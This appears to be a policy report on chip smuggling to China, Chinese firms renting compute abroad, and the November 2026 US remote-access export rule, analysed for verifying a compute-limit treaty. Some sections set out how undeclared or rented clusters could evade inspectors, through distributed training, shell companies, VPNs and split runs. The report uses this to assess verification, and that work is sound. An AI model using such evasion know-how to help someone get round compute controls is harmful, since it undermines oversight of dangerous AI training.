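Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records can differ for innocent reasons, for example if the two countries treat goods in transit differently,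 and some of the servers may have held no AI chips. The result still supports a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands without relying on vendor counts. It also means Chinese customs recorded many of these imports, which would give Beijing a source of data on them besides its tax records.

Grunewald cites a November report in The Information that Megaspeed's Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined, but the figure comes from two anonymous sources who know Huang, and it may overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

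Smuggled chips are a small share of the world's compute but would be a very large addition to what Chinese companies legally own. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" when restricted B300s turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is defensible as a description of the world market, since 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the global stock. But Chinese companies legally owned only a little over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

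The CNAS estimate covers only 2024 and the other two stop at the end of 2025, so none shows whether smuggling has grown or slowed since then. All three also exclude chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why the detection rate matters so much

Suppose investigators had confirmed that 150,000 H100-equivalents reached China, a hypothetical figure close to the 153,000 in the rough calculation above. The total would be 187,500 if they had detected 80% of the trade, but 1.5 million if they had detected 10%. This eightfold difference comes entirely from the detection rate, which nobody can observe.

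Epoch AI estimates the detection rate for chip smuggling at 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It drew on research into other hidden crimes, which found that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier to uncover than drug smuggling, because a company that buys openly leaves years of invoices, and one arrest can expose every earlier shipment.

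There are also reasons to fear that the rate is low. In 2025 a single American export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly keep BIS from investigating inside China. The alleged Huang shipments also suggest a low rate. If they are real and separate from the cases on Epoch AI's list, that list covered less than 40% of the chips now alleged to have been smuggled, and any schemes still unknown would lower that share further.

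This definition of detection is too broad for an inspector, because it counts a case as detected once the public learns that a shipment took place. An inspector would need to know where the machines are now. The Supermicro indictment describes servers leaving for China in spring 2025 but does not give the addresses where they were installed. Until their owners declare them, nearly all of the smuggled chips are hidden for the purposes of a treaty, including those that prosecutors have described in detail.

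### How long would a secret training run take?

The time a training run takes depends on its size, the number of chips and how much useful work each chip does. If an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second, one chip would need 10^9 seconds, or about 11,600 days, for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The run therefore requires about 11,600 chip-days, and dividing that by the number of chips gives its length in days.

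A run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years on 16 H100s, the draft's limit for an unmonitored site. It would take less than two days on 6,600 H100s, which is 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take those 6,600 chips about 175 days.

Ordinary black-market orders are already large enough for the smaller run. One vendor told the New York Times that companies bought 200 to 300 chips from him at a time. If those were H100s, a single order could complete 10^24 FLOP in six to eight weeks. The 2,400 H100s that a broker reportedly obtained for a Chinese appliance company could complete 10^24 FLOP in five days, but would need 16 months for 10^26 FLOP.

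These times assume the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. They also assume the chips average 50% of that peak, since they spend much of the time waiting for data and for each other. Grunewald and Fist assume 40% for training on H100s, which would make every run a quarter longer. Training with 16-bit numbers would double the times. Even with both changes, 6,600 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under five days.

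The chips must also work and be connected by a fast network. ChinaTalk questions how much of the smuggled stock is usable in large clusters, because Nvidia would not repair the chips, but adds that other engineers may be able to. Repairs are some concern for a run on thousands of chips but much less for a run on a few hundred, because the owner could keep some spares.

### Training across several sites

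In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step. This requires very fast links, so the chips usually have to be in one building. A large secret run would therefore need a large secret building, which inspectors could look for.

Newer training methods reduce the need for fast connections between groups of chips. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data between them, although the models were small. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

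Each of those servers held eight H100s, half of what the MIRI draft would allow at an unmonitored site. The draft would still prohibit such an arrangement, because it treats chips working on the same job as a single cluster. But an inspector at one of the sites would see a small, apparently legal server, and would have to discover from its network traffic or software that it was part of a larger cluster.

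Spreading a run across several sites adds no compute and usually wastes some. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could complete 10^24 FLOP in about 72 days if they lost nothing, or in 145 days if they lost half their output to poor coordination. At the same 50% loss, a 10^26 FLOP run on 6,600 chips would take nearly a year instead of 175 days. The actual loss at that scale is uncertain. For small runs, the loss would have to be extreme to make evasion impractical.

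Better algorithms make an undeclared cluster more useful over time, even if its owner adds no chips, because they let a developer reach the same ability with a smaller training run. A run of 10^24 FLOP still takes just as long. If the compute requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, as in the estimate behind the MIRI draft, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years. The 6,600 hidden chips could then train it in 19 days.

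### How complete must a declaration be?

A declaration can miss some chips and still work, as long as those chips could not finish a forbidden run before inspectors found them. For example, if the parties are confident of finding any secret project within 180 days, the undeclared chips must be too few to reach the compute limit in that time.

| Training limit | H100s that reach it in 180 days | Share of 660,000 |
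|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 64 | 0.01% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 640 | 0.1% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6,400 | 1% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 64,000 | 10% |

Owners would have to declare about 99.99% of the smuggled stock under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, or 99% under a limit of 10^26. Uncertainty about the size of the stock makes little difference to these percentages. An undeclared 6,400 H100-equivalents would be 0.4% of the stock if smugglers brought in 1.6 million, and about 2% if they brought in 290,000.

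These percentages assume the worst case, in which all the undeclared chips work on one run. In practice, many owners would hold them, and most of the chips would be busy with other work. That makes the looser limits harder to break, because someone would have to assemble thousands of chips or coordinate many owners without being betrayed. Dispersal helps very little at the 10^24 limit, where one owner with eight ordinary servers has enough compute.

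Outside estimates are far too rough to confirm that a declaration is this complete. If China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the figure would fall within the ranges of both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, and neither range would show whether another 6,400 were missing, or another 200,000. Subtracting the declared chips from an estimate of China's whole stock would not work either, because ChinaTalk's range for chips made by Chinese companies alone runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

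Inspectors would have to look for the undeclared machines themselves, which is much harder under a strict limit because smaller clusters use less electricity. The Supermicro servers imply a draw of roughly 100 megawatts for 80,000 chips, so a cluster of 6,400 would draw about 8 megawatts. That is enough to show up in a utility's records, and the site would need technicians who might talk. Sixty-four chips would draw about 80 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. Inspectors could therefore verify a limit of 10^26 FLOP partly by searching for large undeclared sites, at least while spreading a run over many small ones remains costly. A limit of 10^24 would require the parties to track individual servers, and for many of those already smuggled into China, the manufacturer's records end at a front company in Southeast Asia.

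## What computing do Chinese companies rent outside China?

Chinese companies rent advanced American chips over the internet from data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere. This was usually legal until a US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Nobody knows the total rented, but it is probably at least as large as the stock of smuggled chips.

### Who controls a rented cluster?

A rented cluster can involve up to five parties. One party owns the chips, and a data-centre operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud provider runs the servers and rents them to a tenant. If the tenant is a subsidiary, the fifth party is its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

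The companies in these roles can be in different countries, as at a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. YTL is the operator and Alibaba is the tenant. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Singapore's Megaspeed, is the cloud provider and probably also owns the chips, since it imported chips itself. Malaysia has authority over the building, Singapore over Megaspeed and China over Alibaba, while the United States controls exports of the chips, so each government can demand records from only part of the chain.

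Such arrangements are normal in Southeast Asia. Only 16% of the region's data-centre capacity is self-built, compared with 48% in the United States (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). The rest is colocation, in which one company owns the building and others install servers in it. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators. The two largest, Bridge and DayOne, have ties to China, mainly because ByteDance is an important customer.

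### The documented deals

In the best-documented large deal, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a local cloud provider, Aolani, as TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) reported in March. The chips come in 500 racks of 72, and the project is worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani previously had about $100 million of hardware, so it planned to grow roughly 25-fold for one customer. Nvidia confirmed it had no objection.

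Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). That is $80,000 per chip, slightly more than the roughly $69,000 per chip that Aolani's project is worth. Tencent therefore appears to be paying about as much as the machines cost. Tan adds that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. These customers can use the chips for most of the chips' working life without owning them.

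INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rents on a smaller scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it was using about 2,300 Blackwells, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan considers that many chips enough to refine a leading model but far too few to train a new one. They would still matter under a strict agreement, because that many B200s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about two days.

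Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times story republished by The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The story relies on two unnamed people, according to OODA Loop's summary, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. They said offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The companies lease computing from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

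In March 2025, a group of engineers flew from China to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data rather than send it over the internet. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. The Wall Street Journal first reported the trip, and Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) covered the official responses. Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether anyone had broken local law, and said data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. China's foreign ministry said it required its companies to follow local laws, but opposed any attempt to coerce other countries into restricting cooperation with China. Because of trips like this, a verifier who monitors traffic between a data centre and China could miss both the data going in and the model coming out.

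The most contested case involves Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

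The table also includes a ByteDance cluster in Johor run by the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk treats this cluster as the largest uncertainty among the dedicated overseas sites. The tenants' ultimate parent companies are all Chinese.

| Tenant | Cloud provider | Host country | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (90,000 H100-equivalents) |
| ByteDance | Oracle | Malaysia | Number uncertain |
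| Tencent | Japanese company | Japan | 15,000 B200s (37,500 H100-equivalents) |
| INF Tech | Indonesian data centre | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells (5,750 H100-equivalents) |
| Alibaba | Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Number uncertain |
| Moonshot (alleged) | Uncertain | Thailand | GB300s, number uncertain |

### What the law allowed

All these deals and reports date from before the November 2026 rule. US controls then mostly covered who received a chip and did little to restrict who used it. BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its export licences, but Tan writes that it historically had not. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some overseas renting, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 before it took effect.

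Some kinds of renting were still illegal. An August 2026 article from the Chinese magazine Caijing, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute are rising"), lists three ways to break US law: renting controlled chips without a licence if the company is on the Entity List, using a shell company or false documents to deceive the provider, and shipping the chips on to China.

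Moonshot's case therefore depends partly on whether it rented the servers or acquired them, though the machines and the training run could be identical either way. If it only rented GB300s that a Thai data centre had imported lawfully, the use itself was probably legal in July. Kratsios also said that Moonshot acquired the servers, which would have been a violation because the United States bars sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies even when delivery is outside China.

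Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably do so less often because American agencies can more easily collect intelligence there.

### Training abroad, serving users at home

A company can use rented chips to train a model or to run a finished one for its users (inference). An agreement might treat these uses differently. The MIRI draft, for example, would ban large training runs but would not stop people from running existing models.

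Until November, Chinese AI companies usually trained their models abroad and ran them for users from data centres in China. Several people in the data-centre business told Caijing that many companies had settled on this compromise because training needs the most powerful chips, while inference can run on weaker ones. Tom's Hardware describes the same division, with Huawei's and other Chinese chips handling a growing share of inference. DeepSeek is an exception, because it stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US ban and continued to train in China. Some other training also stays in China because Chinese law bars private user data from leaving the country.

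Long-distance communication delays are a weak reason to doubt that rented chips are useful for large training runs, as ChinaTalk does. A run on one overseas cluster needs very fast links between the chips in the building, but the engineers in China only have to send instructions and check the results. Distance is more of a problem for inference, where a user is waiting for an answer. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also describe the kind of training that ChinaTalk considers unlikely.

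The November rule could reverse the pattern. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects that Chinese developers may train in China and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This would simplify one problem for an agreement, since China's government has clear authority over training on its territory. Rented clusters would still need checks, because the same B200s can do both training and inference, and a tenant that had declared a cluster for inference could start training on it within hours.

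### How much is rented?

The three deals with published chip counts total about 133,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of all the computing Chinese companies rent abroad are several times higher. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation used a range of sizes for each known project, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered deals. The published chip counts make up only 13% of the median, so most of it depends on assumptions.

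King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. The upper figure assumes that Chinese companies rent every chip available for anyone to rent. To calculate it, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left 16 million. Subtracting the chips that leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and further adjustments reduced this to about 9 million.

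King's lower figure and ChinaTalk's median are fairly similar, but both draw on much of the same press coverage. Only the providers could supply better data, and they do not publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves customers with headquarters in China, and none would say. As far as King knows, providers do not tell the US government either. Deal announcements are an imperfect substitute, because a company may announce a cluster long before the chips arrive.

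The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips make up 23% of China's compute in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027, according to Garcia Herrero. She reports that two-thirds of the overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's medians imply a higher share, about 37%. Some of the difference may come from how the two estimates treat smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which are also hard to count. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese ownership exclude offshore rentals, so a negotiator who relied on them would substantially underestimate the compute Chinese companies can use.

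### What would Chinese developers lose?

Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If compute alone determined the schedule, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute was abroad. This estimate is rough because staff, data and research also affect release dates, but it suggests that Moonshot depends more on renting than the average Chinese company does.

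Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to finish training its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and release it by the end of 2026. One person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), so chips don't explain the whole delay. Z.AI also has ways to get by with less compute. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

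Chinese-made chips are not yet an adequate replacement. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading ones, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below the H100. Their makers also compete with phone and car companies for limited capacity at SMIC, China's main chip foundry. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* said Chinese companies would build new computing centres with domestic servers next year anyway, accepting slower progress and lower returns.

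### What has changed since November 2026?

Chinese companies started preparing before the rule appeared. By 12 November, one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in overseas capacity, and other companies had asked data-centre operators about reserving capacity. Reuters attributed these details to three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

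A week later the rule began to require a US licence for large rentals to Chinese companies. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI, so Chinese tenants may still be using many of the same chips. Suppliers and lenders have reacted before the deadline. Yicai Global reports that Nvidia told partners to suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that lenders delayed a loan extension for a Malaysian data-centre company with many Chinese clients. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled.

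Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). A cluster could therefore change owner, tenant and even country before anyone had declared it under an agreement. *No Red Flags* also notes that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, though American inspectors would have easy access to those sites.

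### Easy to find, hard to attribute

A large rented cluster leaves far more public evidence than one built with smuggled chips. The operator needs land, a power connection and often a bank loan, and the chips go through customs under a real company's name.

However, finding the building does not identify the cluster, which from outside would look much like any other tenant's racks. Johor's data centres had contracts for more than 2.3 gigawatts of capacity by 2026, up from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023, according to research that Caijing cites. At the power per chip implied by the Supermicro servers, ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would need about 45 megawatts, or roughly 2% of the 2026 capacity.

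Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. Another 31% has unidentified tenants, and if all of them are Chinese, the share rises to 63%. These figures cover all data-centre capacity, much of which holds ordinary servers, so they cannot be converted into numbers of AI chips.

A tenant that wanted to hide could be much harder to identify. Tan describes how it might rent through anonymous shell companies, disguise its location with a virtual private network, and split a training run among several clusters so that no provider saw its full size. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means to. A provider might therefore know who pays the bill but not who owns the customer or whether the chips are training a model.

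Smuggled servers stay with their owner, and an inspector who finds them can examine them and question whoever has them. With rented chips, the evidence may disappear when the contract ends, because the provider can erase the drives and rent the servers to someone else. By then, the customer's engineers may have taken the finished model back to China.

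## How far do US export rules reach into third countries?

US export rules apply to American AI chips wherever the chips are, so the United States can restrict a data centre in Malaysia without authority over Malaysian territory. Since 19 November 2026 the rules have covered large rentals to Chinese companies as well as sales. They are meant to keep computing power from China, though, and a verifier could use only part of the information they produce.

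### Jurisdiction over the chip

US export controls continue to apply to goods after they leave the country. A company may need a licence to export a chip from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user or use within the same foreign country. A Malaysian company that sells Nvidia servers to another company in Johor can therefore break American law even if no American takes part in the deal.

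Many AI chips never pass through the United States, because factories in Taiwan make them for American designers. The foreign direct product rule covers these chips by putting a foreign-made product under US control if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory that depends on American equipment. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to every destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule. US controls usually exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content. The November rule denies this exemption to anyone who knows of a prohibited use, so they cannot avoid US controls by building a controlled chip into a foreign server.

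For years these rules did not cover renting computing power. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A customer in Shenzhen can log in to a server in Johor and receive results without any chip crossing a border.

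The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no police powers in Malaysia or Thailand. Its main threat against a foreign company is to cut off future supplies of American technology, for example by adding the company to the Entity List. In November BIS also warned governments that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system.

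### Changes from 2023 to mid-2026

In November 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could still rent access to them through a cloud provider.

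The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further. It set out worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and new controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers adjusted during training). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Because the rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips, exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement was still in force everywhere outside the United States, but that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

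Meanwhile, the United States had relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as the H200. The exporter must certify that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users who are located, or have parent companies, in China or seven other places.

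This relaxation did not extend to Chinese companies abroad. A company in Shanghai can get case-by-case review for H200s it wants to install in China, but BIS will presume against a licence if its Singapore subsidiary wants the same chips. This difference would suit an agreement between the two governments quite well, though it may look odd as export control, because China could declare chips on its own territory without a host country's help.

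### The November 2026 rule

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the government is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

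The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or the other listed countries. The rental itself does not require a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban.

An H100 has a TPP of just over 15,800, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or roughly 300 B200s. Four of the 500 racks in ByteDance's Malaysian project would stay below the threshold, but five would exceed it. Even INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia, the smallest of the rentals with a published chip count, is more than seven times the threshold.

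The threshold applies to "linked data centers" as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between several of its buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether the threshold covers sites that have different owners and are connected only by the customer's own training software. It is also unclear whether two Chinese tenants with 500 H100s each would be counted together and so exceed the limit, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers in one passage to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies".

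The rules also cover later changes of use. For example, a Thai provider might import chips for local hospitals and then decide to rent most of them to a Chinese developer. If the rental exceeds the threshold, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

Providers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older deployments are contestable. A provider might argue that it imported its chips lawfully and has not exported or transferred anything since. BIS can threaten the provider's future supplies without winning that argument, but the threat means little to a provider that needs no more American chips.

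BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos an online service shows its users, because it considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance could benefit a great deal from this, since TikTok depends on such a system. But the exemption depends on what software the chips run, and the same chips can often run other programs. A provider would have to notice if its tenant switched from recommending videos to training a language model.

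The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company in Johor would still need a licence to serve a Chinese tenant above the TPP threshold.

Leaving aside recommender systems and companies on the Entity List, the rules now work roughly as follows.

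| Location | Operator | User | Licence needed to supply the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Malaysian company | Local customers | Yes |
| Malaysia | American company | Local customers | No, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysia | American company | Chinese company above 12,000,000 TPP | Yes |
| Japan | Japanese company | Chinese company above 12,000,000 TPP | Yes |
| Japan | Japanese company | Chinese company below 12,000,000 TPP | No |
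| Japan | Chinese company's subsidiary | Itself | Yes, and BIS presumes against it |
| United States | American company | Chinese company | No |

The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories make on their customers. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they had certain kinds of evidence that it was not. BIS now lets them accept fewer kinds of evidence, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is. This will make it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and order it from Taiwan through a foreign subsidiary.

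### Nvidia's reported halt

Nvidia's reported suspension of server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand seems to go further than the rule requires. Dell, Supermicro and other partners told customers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* that the Financial Times based its 26 November report on three unnamed people and that Nvidia declined to comment.

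The halt may last only until the companies decide how to meet the new requirements, but the newspaper did not say. The rule lets suppliers apply for licences and exempts American companies in these countries from the country requirement. A halt on all orders would therefore go further than the law requires and would hurt buyers with no Chinese customers as much as those with many. Brazil, the fifth country in the rule, is not on the reported list.

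### Two bills in Congress

Neither of the two most relevant bills was law in early December 2026. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would allow the Commerce Department to regulate remote access directly, without relying on a shipment or transfer of chips. It would cover foreign persons who use a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. It would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote regulations.

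The bill would matter most for data centres inside the United States. As Tan points out, selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if its parent is foreign, so BIS has few ways to restrict what the company's Chinese customers do. The bill's definition also includes negligent access, which a provider could allow without the "knowledge" that the November rule requires. Criminal penalties would still require the same proof of intent.

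The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Republican and Democratic senators had already introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which went to the same committee. An earlier bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

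The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to add technical measures that detect and prevent smuggling, according to a summary from the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). Accounts of the bill's progress conflict, but the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) states that on 26 March the House Foreign Affairs Committee ordered it reported, which sends it on towards the full House. The vote was 42 to 0, and The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* listed House passage as still pending afterwards.

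Supporters have since tried to attach chip legislation to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Chip Security Act was expected in the Senate's version. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the final defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His support could help both bills. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

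### The dispute over restricting rentals

The basic argument for these controls is that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip to a Chinese company and then let the company use the same chip over the internet. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule closed loopholes China had been "exploiting for years". Tan, who sets out the case for and against cloud controls, writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries.

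Tan also describes a bargaining argument. China's response to the offer of H200s has been lukewarm, partly because its companies could rent better chips abroad. If they lost that option, a licence to buy H200s would be worth more, and American negotiators could ask for more in return.

The controls may cause the US to lose intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country, so its agencies may be able to learn what Chinese developers are working on. Tan leaves open how valuable this intelligence is. It is probably less valuable for the clusters in Southeast Asia than it first appears, because many tenants there rent from non-American companies.

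China could also retaliate. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and China responded with broad restrictions on rare earth exports, though American tariffs were part of the reason. Both sides suspended these measures in a one-year truce. China still makes 93% of the world's magnets, a crucial input for American weapons, so it could apply the same pressure again. Supporters of the November rule can reply that BIS could approve more licences if a dispute escalates. That gives the two governments something to negotiate over, but it might not prevent the first round of retaliation.

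Before November, opponents could argue that Washington had only one chance to cut off rentals and should save it until Chinese AI became more dangerous. Washington has now used much of that leverage. It can still choose how strictly to handle the applications and threaten to refuse more of them later.

Over time, the controls could push data centres towards Chinese chips. Checking the ownership of every customer costs money, and a provider with Huawei hardware may avoid much of the American paperwork. For now, as Tan notes, Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to spare for export. That shortage limits the shift in 2026, but it will matter less as Chinese factories increase their output, and nobody can be sure how much the controls themselves will speed up that increase.

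### Could the rules double as verification?

A verifier wants to know which large clusters exist, who uses them and what they are training. The November rule could help with the first two. A provider has to apply to BIS to legally keep a large Chinese tenant, and the applications together would come close to listing the main rented clusters, which outside researchers have only been able to estimate. Exporters' reports would add many sites that American companies own in the five listed countries.

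The list would be only as good as the knowledge of the companies that supplied it. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a seller cannot escape responsibility by deliberately avoiding the facts. But an honest seller deceived by a customer may know nothing. In the Supermicro and Aperia cases, buyers allegedly lied to server makers about who would use the machines, and a shell company could lie to a cloud provider about its ultimate parent in the same way. BIS would struggle to check every answer. According to Tan, assessments by the US Government Accountability Office found that BIS was already stretched thin by hardware controls. Tan expects most of the vetting to fall on the providers, which lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

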